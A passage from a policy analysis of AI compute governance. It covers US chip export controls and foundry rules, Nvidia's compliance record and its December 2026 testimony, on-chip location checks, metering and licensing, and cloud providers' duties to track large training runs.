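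- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

The foundry doesn't have to trust the customer's transistor count. The rule defines the count as

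approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

where the density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The foundry knows both quantities. At the H100's density, about 98 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would take up some 305 square millimetres, well under half the area of an H100. Many phone and laptop processors fit within that.

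Transistor count is a crude measure of performance, and the limit will catch some large chips that have nothing to do with AI. The Bureau accepted this to get a test that a factory can carry out. It placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while there are far more designers and packaging companies working with them.

The rule changes little in the daily business of approved designers. Start-up designers face much more scrutiny, and their position will become harder when the general route to authorised status closes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the closing date from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer that has applied for approval keeps authorised status for only 180 days.

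Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), says the government was not fully enforcing the foundry rule's restrictions on Chinese shell companies ordering chips from TSMC and Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), reduces the ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is in a country for which AI chips need a licence.

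### Which parts depend on Nvidia, on TSMC or on American machines

The chip controls rest on different kinds of market power, and they would not all weaken together.

| Control | Who carries the duty | Legal hook | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter imposing a licence requirement on one company | The vendor named in it | The vendor's location | Nvidia's dominance |
| Licence for chips above the thresholds | Whoever exports them | Location of the exporter or origin of the chips | Few important vendors, but many possible resellers |
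| Case-by-case sales to China | The exporter | Export from the United States | Chinese demand for Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Foundry due diligence | Foundries and packaging companies | American technology in the plant | TSMC's dominance |
| Foreign direct product rule | Anyone who ships the chip | American technology in the plant | The lack of alternatives to American tools |

Only the letters depend heavily on Nvidia. The performance thresholds cover any company's chips, so if Nvidia lost half its sales to new American designers, the licence requirement would apply to those firms too. The Bureau would, however, have more exporters to supervise and more applications to read.

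TSMC's position makes the foundry rule easier to enforce. If a designer moved its orders to Samsung or Intel, the chips would still fall under American jurisdiction, because those companies' factories are also full of American equipment. But enforcement would be harder with more advanced foundries, since each would have to identify suspicious customers and a dishonest designer could try them in turn.

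The most basic of these dependencies is on American technology. A foundry that could make competitive AI chips without American tools or software would fall outside the foreign direct product rule. The United States also controls chipmaking equipment to try to delay this, which protects the legal basis of its chip controls. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV.

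### What the controls have stopped and what has leaked

Without export controls, Chinese companies would surely own more than their roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, since China has some of the world's largest internet companies and Nvidia once dominated the Chinese market for AI chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The US controls were only partly responsible, because by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell. The controls may also have encouraged the development of Chinese substitutes.

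The smuggling looks more serious when compared with Chinese companies' lawful holdings than with Nvidia's sales. If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate came from Nvidia, they made up about 5 per cent (range 2 to 12 per cent) of what the company had sold since 2022. That would be a respectable result for a control on a small, valuable product sold all over the world. But Chinese companies lawfully owned only a little over 1 million H100e, so the smuggled chips would have been nearly 40 per cent of the combined total, with a range of about a fifth to three fifths.

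An earlier estimate is consistent with this. Writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. If those chips were roughly as powerful as an H100, the median would be about 4 per cent of Nvidia's sales that year. Both ranges are wide because successful smuggling leaves few traces, so researchers have to infer the total from court cases, resale listings, company accounts and journalists' investigations.

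Congress held hearings in December 2026 after reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. McGuire says that the most important question for Congress was how many chips had been diverted, and that the hearings did not answer it.

Some chips reach Chinese companies legally. The controls apply to exports, not to sales inside the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies can therefore sell AI chips without a licence to the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker, even if the parent is on the Entity List, the US list of companies that face special export restrictions. Taking the chips out of the country does require a licence, but by then they belong to a buyer whose parent the government already distrusts. Renting chips abroad was another legal route until November 2026.

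The foundry leak and the estimated smuggling each amount to roughly 650,000 H100e, but they call for different remedies. The TSMC dies went through one factory, which could have stopped the whole flow had it identified the customer. Smuggled chips pass through many resellers after the vendor has been paid, so no single company downstream of Nvidia sees more than a small part of the trade.

### The vendor as enforcer

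Nvidia is better placed than the Bureau to notice a suspicious order. It decides which customers get scarce chips, certifies cloud partners, sends engineers to help them build clusters and provides the software they run. It can often tell whether a buyer has the money, electricity and customers to use what it is ordering. A company that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips also has good reason to answer Nvidia's questions.

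An exporter that comes across a red flag must investigate, and if it can't resolve the problem it should ask the Bureau for advice or apply for a licence. Many offences depend on what the exporter knew. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which investigators can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Even so, a company that asks little about its customers may have a defence if prosecutors can't show that its ignorance was deliberate, and it avoids finding problems it would then have to act on.

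Profit pulls in the same direction. Consider only the civil fine, and suppose the vendor's gain on a doubtful sale is a fraction *g* of the price. If the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is *p*, the expected fine exceeds the gain when

2*p* > *g*, or *p* > *g* / 2

Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue after the direct costs of production. With *g* at 0.75, the chance of a maximum fine would have to be above 37 per cent to deter the sale. A lower chance would deter real companies, because they also risk prison sentences, lost export privileges and damage to their reputation. The gain is also much smaller when Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else, so turning away a doubtful customer costs it very little while demand exceeds supply. The conflict of interest would become more serious in a slump.

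Nvidia's critics can point to what its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said about chip diversion. He had said publicly that there was no evidence of it. On 1 December 2026 he gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee and its select committee on China a private interview that lasted about 12 hours. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Republican chair said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" on smuggling and accused him of wilful blindness. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). This tally, released by the interviewers, doesn't show whether Huang was being evasive or knew only as much about individual orders as a chief executive ordinarily would.

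Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, went well beyond the evidence in writing that Huang had admitted that Nvidia itself smuggled chips. In the transcript passage quoted in support, Huang acknowledges reports of smuggling and does not deny that it happened. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*, reports that Huang stated a "firm belief" that Nvidia broke no US laws.

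Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some of Nvidia's chips might be reaching China, although Reuters had reported in June 2023 on an underground market for them in Shenzhen. He would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he argued that he couldn't be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him.

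Huang's point about his customers is valid, since Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors and so has limited control over who gets them. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, after which other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The incident also counts against Nvidia, because a vendor that has identified a risky buyer could warn its other customers, tell the government or reduce supplies to those who ignore the warning. McGuire calls it at least "a massive compliance failure" and leaves it to investigators to determine what Nvidia knew.

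Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme on 30 November 2026, the day before the House interview. The company will require specialised AI clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips, and will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. The board had already set up a committee to oversee export controls.

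The software covered just over 100,000 data centre chips at the time of the announcement, less than 1.5 per cent of the 7 million recent chips that Huang had counted by October 2025. The new requirement will raise coverage, but it exempts American operators, including the American affiliates of Chinese companies. The compliance officer reports to the board, which gives the officer some protection from the sales side of the business, but still also reports to the chief executive, whose own decisions are now under investigation.

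Nvidia can also change a voluntary programme at any time. The Bureau could make the same measures binding by attaching them to export licences, as it did with customer checks and laboratory tests for the H200. It could then send its own inspectors to verify the results. McGuire wants investigators to go further and trace how many chips went to each data centre, working with Nvidia and all its customers, because Nvidia's records cover only the first sale.

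## Monitoring and limits built into the chips

A vendor normally loses control of a chip after selling it. It could keep some control by building in a mechanism that reports the chip's location, measures how much computation it has done, or slows it down unless someone renews its permission to run. A rule on vendors could then still have an effect during the years an operator has the chip.

All three mechanisms rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The private key, which must stay secret, produces signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia already fuses keys onto each H100 during manufacture, as part of a security system that checks the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it).

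### Location: a signed reply against the clock

Suppose a cloud company tells the US government that its H100s are in Malaysia, near Singapore. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how the chips could support this claim:

1. A chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, a computer at a known location.
2. The server sends a challenge, such as a random number, and starts timing.
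3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and converts the delay into a distance.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be in the area where their distances overlap.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. This gives a firm upper limit:

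maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the real distance would usually be below 1,000 kilometres. A regulator that suspects cheating should still use the larger figure, because a radio link can carry the signal at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

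If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. The method is much weaker near a border. A data centre 100 kilometres from China would need a server very close by and a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds to show it is not in China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for such sites.

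An operator can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator could treat a chip whose reply time doesn't rule out China as if it were there. Regulators could estimate a chip's location more precisely by assuming typical internet speeds, but an operator with a private fibre line could then make a chip look closer than it is.

A chip's reply to a location check proves that its private key was within a certain distance of the checking server at that moment. If the owner can copy the key onto a chip in Singapore, that chip can reply in place of one in Shenzhen. Even a reply from the right chip does not show who is using it, so a customer in China could be renting it over the network.

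The vendor has to protect the key, write the firmware that answers challenges and give the verifier a list of public keys. A government, a contractor or the vendor itself could run the servers. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons would need another method.

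### Metering: counting the work

AI chips such as the H100 already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent between chips. To turn these counters into a meter, the vendor would have to make the chip keep a running total that the owner cannot reset and sign each reading with its private key. A regulator with the public key could then check the readings and add them up.

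Besides operations, a vendor could meter clock cycles or energy use. The hardware researcher James Petrie favours clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are harder to tamper with and roughly track the number of operations in training. O'Gara and colleagues see value in metering several quantities, since an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

A signed reading proves how much work one chip has done. In the Norwegian example, 90 days of training at 40 per cent of the rated 8-bit speed would add about 6 × 10²¹ operations to each of 10,000 meters, or half as many if the chips used 16-bit arithmetic. A single reading could not distinguish one large training run from three months of small jobs, so the regulator also needs to know which chips were working together. The easiest way to find out is from the operator's records. Researchers at RAND, a research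 institute, calculated that a developer could disguise the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²². Meters would record the correct total, but their readings alone would not show that the runs belonged together.

Ansari compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** Adapting them is cheapest, but they are also the easiest to manipulate, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.
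- **A separate processor in a sealed enclosure.** This "guarantee processor" watches everything going into and out of the AI chip and can erase its keys if someone breaks in. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- **Thousands of small security blocks.** Petrie's design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is physically exposed. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to defend against attacks such as reading a key from changes in power consumption.

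### Licensing: permission that runs out

A licence limits how much work a metered chip can do. The licence provider signs a small digital file that contains the licence's serial number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of work. To prevent forgery, the chip checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the vendor has stored in memory that the owner cannot change. The chip also checks that the licence is for that chip, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips, and that the serial number is new, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice.

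If the licence passes, the chip runs at full speed until it has used up its metered allowance, then slows down or stops. In one proposal from RAND, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, so the idea works commercially, although Intel did not design its system to withstand a hostile government.

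The chip can make all these checks without an internet connection. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that someone could deliver renewals by hand to an isolated site, such as a military data centre. Location checks over the internet would not work there.

Licensing also moves the most important secret from the chip to the provider, which holds a key that can authorise any chip. With location checks and metering, each chip has its own private key, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that chip. Anyone who stole the provider's key could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and the provider could shut down a foreign country's data centres by refusing renewals. The provider could be the vendor, a government, or a group of governments that must approve licences jointly. If a chip is running at full speed, the provider must have approved it recently, but this does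 not show what the chip is computing.

If each of the 7 million recent Nvidia chips that Huang counted by October 2025 needed a new licence every 30 days, the provider would issue nearly three per second, which is easy for a computer. But a smuggler could use a stolen chip for up to a month. Daily licences would shorten that to a day but make every data centre more vulnerable to an outage at the provider.

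### Which mechanisms are ready?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on compute. Some would work inside the chip, and others, such as inspections, outside it. The review rates how close each mechanism is to use, and a mechanism can have more than one rating because simple versions are often closer than secure ones.

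| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, cloud access limits, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, a chip registry, know-your-customer checks |
| Requires research and development | Metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches, licences enforced by the chip |
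| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties have signed, limits on networking built into the chip |

The mechanisms that are ready mostly rely on operators' records, inspectors or customs officers. Most mechanisms that need new hardware still require research, which is a disadvantage of governing through vendors. Location checks are the main exception because they can use security features that the H100 already has.

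Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. These include metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches. A national regulator can fine a company for lying or inspect its offices. A treaty partner has much less recourse and must assume that the other government has the chips, specialist laboratories and a motive to cheat.

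Ansari argues that such a treaty doesn't need unbreakable chips. Opening a chip and editing its circuits is slow, and even a government could hardly do it thousands of times. Inspectors might also find the traces. The more serious danger is a flaw that affects every chip at once, such as a backdoor inserted at the foundry or a firmware bug that one person discovers and everyone else can exploit.

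Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, not on a panel of engineers. He chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed, and he acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Location checks may already deserve a higher rating where the operator cooperates, since Nvidia's tracking software runs on more than 100,000 chips.

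Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms built into the chip, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari thinks monitoring and limits built into chips may come too late. Governments can most easily require new chip features while a few companies in cooperative countries make nearly all the advanced chips. He expects this period to end between about 2032 and 2036, as chip manufacturing spreads, AI developers learn to train models across many sites, and better algorithms reduce the compute they need. He takes these dates from the edges of two scenarios rather than deriving them from a model, so they aren't precise to within a year or two.

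Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across many sites over ordinary internet connections. This makes it harder to find a training run by looking for one large cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues think it is less likely to affect location checks and licensing, which work on each chip separately. Better algorithms weaken any rule based on the amount of compute, whoever has to comply with it. For on-chip mechanisms, the most important trend is the spread of chip manufacturing, but TSMC still makes nearly all the leading chips outside China.

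### How quickly a new feature would spread

The four-year estimate for deployment looks long at the current rate of growth. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, and from some date every new chip has a certain feature. After 14 months, capacity has doubled twice and is four times as large. The old chips are then a quarter of the total and the new ones 75 per cent. In general,

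coverage = s × (1 − 2^(−t/d))

where *t* is the number of months since the feature became standard, *d* is the doubling time and *s* is the share of new capacity that comes from vendors with the feature. If all vendors take part, *s* is 1. If only Nvidia does, *s* is about 0.65, its share of sales in 2025.

| Months since the feature became standard | All vendors | Only Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 33% |
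| 14 | 75% | 49% |
| 28 | 94% | 61% |
| 48 | 99% | 64% |

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, Nvidia's share stays the same and nobody retires old chips. Retirement would raise coverage, because the oldest chips don't have the feature, while slower growth would lower it. With a doubling time of nine months, close to the recent trend in quarterly sales, coverage after 14 months would be 66 per cent for all vendors and 43 per cent for Nvidia alone. Even if sales stayed level from the day the feature became standard, coverage for all vendors would reach 58 per cent in 14 months.

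At the current pace, a feature in every chip would cover most capacity well before four years. If it took 14 months to spread, the whole process could finish between August 2029 and early 2032, before even Ansari's pessimistic date. Four years is more plausible if vendors add the feature to one product at a time and keep selling older models. If only Nvidia adds the feature, coverage would change little after the second year, because it can never exceed Nvidia's market share.

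A high percentage can still leave a lot of compute uncovered. The older chips would keep working, and those sold by the end of 2025 had a capacity of about 20 million H100e, enough for 2,000 clusters the size of the Norwegian one. Someone who wanted to avoid the feature could buy them second-hand. Gomes accepts this as a transitional problem and compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments set stricter standards for new production but tolerated the old for some years. The comparison is less reassuring if a single hidden cluster could do serious harm.

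Software can avoid part of the delay. Nvidia could offer location checks on H100s it has already sold because those chips already contain the keys. The owner would still have to install the software, which a smuggler has no reason to do.

### Why each vendor needs its own version

Each vendor would have to design and test its own metering mechanism, and a regulator would have to check each one. Nvidia and AMD chips have different circuits, store keys differently and run different firmware, and Google's TPUs differ from both. What the mechanism counts can also vary, because chips divide the same calculation into different steps.

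Vendors could share some of the work. Landmark servers can communicate with any chip that uses an agreed format, and several companies could use the same open-source security component, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Gomes expects chipmakers to prefer one international standard to different requirements in every market. If Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all took part, coverage after 14 months would be about 72 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Nvidia alone. Huawei would supply most of the remainder, and American rules are unlikely to make it cooperate.

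These mechanisms are less informative when the vendor also owns the chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to operators, but as a separate company it can check what they report. Google designs its TPUs, controls their firmware and runs most of them in its own data centres. A signed reading from a TPU would therefore show only what Google's own system had recorded, and Google would also know exactly how the protection worked.

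A regulator could deal with this by having an outside body review the firmware, control the licence key and compare randomly selected chips with the approved design. Location checks would add less in Google's case, since a TPU that stays in a Google building never passes through a reseller. TPUs that Google sells to other companies would need the same checks as Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

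Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is the most advanced mechanism of this kind in commercial use. Nvidia presents it as a way for customers to prove where their chips are when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. It is a reporting tool, so the Bureau cannot use it to limit what a chip does. Nvidia's wider compliance programme requires the software at AI clouds outside the United States. A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

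The software can help catch smugglers if Nvidia knows which chips should be reporting. If one of those chips disappears from the system, that is a reason to send an inspector. But if Nvidia sold a chip through a distributor and never learned who bought it, a lack of reports from that chip is not evidence of smuggling.

Congress may soon require some form of tracking by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip bills that leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December, and its final wording could still change.

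A House committee passed one version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. It could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

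The Act could therefore become law without changing any chips. The vendor would have to build location checks if the Commerce Department chose them, while much of the practical burden of inspections would fall on operators. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections give a dishonest operator time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Her criticism is sound, and the Department could address it by requiring visits at short notice.

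The requirement also applies only to chips exported from the United States, but about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up inside the country. This limit is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but if a buyer in the United States smuggles its chips out, the Commerce Department has no signal to follow.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Both sides can be partly right, because Fleet Intelligence shows that tracking is possible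 when customers cooperate, but nobody has shown that it would withstand owners determined to break it.

**Can foreign buyers trust these controls?** A location check reveals to another government where a country's data centres are, and a licence can give that government the power to shut them down. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political rather than technical, because many countries would not accept a single government holding that power. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip loses its licence would make abuse harder, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The Chip Security Act avoids the worst of this problem because it focuses on detecting diversion, and a chip can report its location without an off-switch.

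Three companies that develop location technology told congressional leaders in June 2026 that better location verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, though they would profit from a law requiring it. Opponents, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear that American companies would lose exports, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises an NBC report. The effect probably depends on what buyers get in return. If the US government more readily approved exports to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates of chips whose location could be verified, many buyers might accept the tracking. If it imposed tracking and kept every existing restriction, buyers would have one more reason to consider Huawei.

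## Duties placed on clouds, data centres and AI developers

A government could require cloud providers to record what their customers do and to act on those records, whatever brand of chip the providers run. Operators already measure AI work because they charge for it. Most mechanisms for measuring it inside a chip still need years of engineering, and every vendor would have to build its own version. A government could also regulate the companies that train the models, as the European Union and several American states now do.

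### Four roles for a compute provider

Governments already rely on banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and on airlines to check passengers and refuse to board some of them. Heim and colleagues propose a similar role for compute providers and point out that there are far fewer providers able to host frontier AI than there are banks.

The provider is responsible for guarding the building, isolating customers from one another and keeping the firmware up to date. The customer remains responsible for its own staff and software. Heim and colleagues think good industry practice protects a model against most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. They suggest higher standards for data centres that can train frontier models, much as the United States already sets for those that hold health or defence data.

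A record-keeping duty would require providers to record who rented which hardware and for how long. In most cases the provider would keep these records itself and hand them over only when the law required it. The records would help investigators find out who built a system that had caused harm. Reporting to the government unprompted is a separate duty, which regulators might reserve for very large training runs.

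Verification takes more effort. If developers must notify the government before a training run above a certain size, the cloud provider could ask for proof of the notification before it allocates the chips, then compare the customer's stated plan with what the chips do. It would also have to establish who ultimately owns the customer. Banks do this for high-risk clients, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports, and a cloud provider could afford to do the same for the few customers who rent compute on this scale.

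A cloud can enforce rules by closing an account, slowing a job down or withdrawing some of the chips while a regulator investigates. These steps are technically easy, but a cloud cannot yet block one particular model and leave the customer's other work alone unless it reads the customer's code. The legal problem is harder, because a cloud needs to know when it must cut off a customer, and the customer needs a way to appeal.

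### What a cloud can see without reading its customers' data

Clouds collect a great deal of information to send bills, fix faults and detect fraud. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what is available:

| Information | Examples | Do clouds collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
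| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No | The cloud normally cannot inspect it |

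Billing records are the most useful because they are hard to falsify. A customer can't easily use 50,000 chips for a month and pay for only 5,000. Customer details are the weakest evidence because a customer can invent a company name. This is a problem for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule aimed at people with a reason to lie.

Confidential computing might eventually let a cloud check the content as well. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can sign a statement about the work inside it. A developer could, for example, prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. Several organisations are developing the software, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use.

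### How many chip-hours make 10²⁶ operations

Several laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cloud doesn't bill for operations, but it can convert them into chip-hours:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

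10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

That is 100,000 H100s for 29 days, or 10,000 for about ten months. The same formula works for any other chip:

| Chip | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 2,500 | 28 million | 12 days |
| AMD MI325X | About 1,300 | 53 million | 22 days |
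| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 70 million | 29 days |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | About 320 | 217 million | 90 days |

The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout, although real figures vary with the chip, its software and the engineers' skill. The legal threshold is the same in every row. A new chip vendor would mean adding one row, and the regulator would need only an accurate data sheet from that vendor.

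The result depends heavily on the assumptions, however. In an example from Heim and colleagues, 60,000 H100s need 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations, or 130 million chip-hours. The formula gives 83 million at the same utilisation. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the chip-hours, because the H100 is then twice as fast and the thresholds count operations regardless of bit length. Unless a regulator publishes a standard method, two honest cloud providers could report very different totals for the same job.

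### Telling a training run from other work

Chip-hours measure how much computing a customer uses, but not what the customer uses it for. A company that rents 100,000 chips for a month may be training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering users' questions.

Training a model and serving it to users produce different patterns of chip use and network traffic. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves users would exchange data over the internet all day.

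Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy, using a public MIT dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs. Others have had similar success with different kinds of large-scale computing, in some cases using only power draw.

Heim and colleagues give several reasons why a commercial cloud might do worse. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than they would be among real customers. They also used only a few hardware configurations. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the accuracy against customers who disguise their work.

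Even 95 per cent accuracy would be too low if a cloud applied the classifier to every job. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs in a year and the law requires it to report 10 of them. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable jobs and about 500 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags will be correct.

A cloud can reduce false alarms by sorting customers by size first. Even at full rated speed with 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 cluster would need 14 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the cloud can ignore any customer that uses less. If 50 jobs remain and 10 are reportable, the same classifier would raise only about 2 false alarms. The cloud could then ask the flagged customers what they were doing, as a bank does with an unusual payment. Billing records therefore provide most of the useful information, and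 the classifier helps only with the few remaining cases.

Customers can defeat a size filter by dividing a run among several clouds or accounts. If a developer trained a model for about five days at each of six clouds in turn, using 100,000 H100s each time, no cloud would bill more than about 12 million chip-hours. But each would see 100,000 chips working at once, so Heim and colleagues recommend that clouds monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. Clouds would also have to share some information with one another, since only their combined records would reveal the whole run.

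### American rules for clouds: one revoked, one never finished

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first American attempt to use operators in this way. It required companies to report the existence, location and capacity of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition excluded large collections of chips that could not work together on one model.

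About 101,000 H100s have a combined capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the order also required developers to report their training runs. An operator with 90,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, although it could have completed such a run in just over a month. The rule would have given the government a list of the largest sites, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it would have missed others capable of training frontier models.

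The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. The government had jurisdiction over the companies because they were present in the United States. Heim and colleagues doubt that the Act could support continuous monitoring, and the order contained no method for checking what companies reported.

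For foreign customers, the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American clouds, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that trained a model above the threshold. Critics objected that checking every foreign customer would invade privacy and put American clouds at a disadvantage while doing little to stop cyberattacks. A rule confined to the largest customers would avoid most of the harm to privacy and competitiveness.

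President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalised the KYC rule by then, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The department could still complete the identity checks, because they also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021. Customer checks have meanwhile returned as conditions on chip licences.

Even if finished, the rule would have let the government make a cloud provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it would not have let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. It did not cover American customers. Covering them would probably take an act of Congress, since emergency economic powers apply only to dealings with foreigners.

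### Rules for developers

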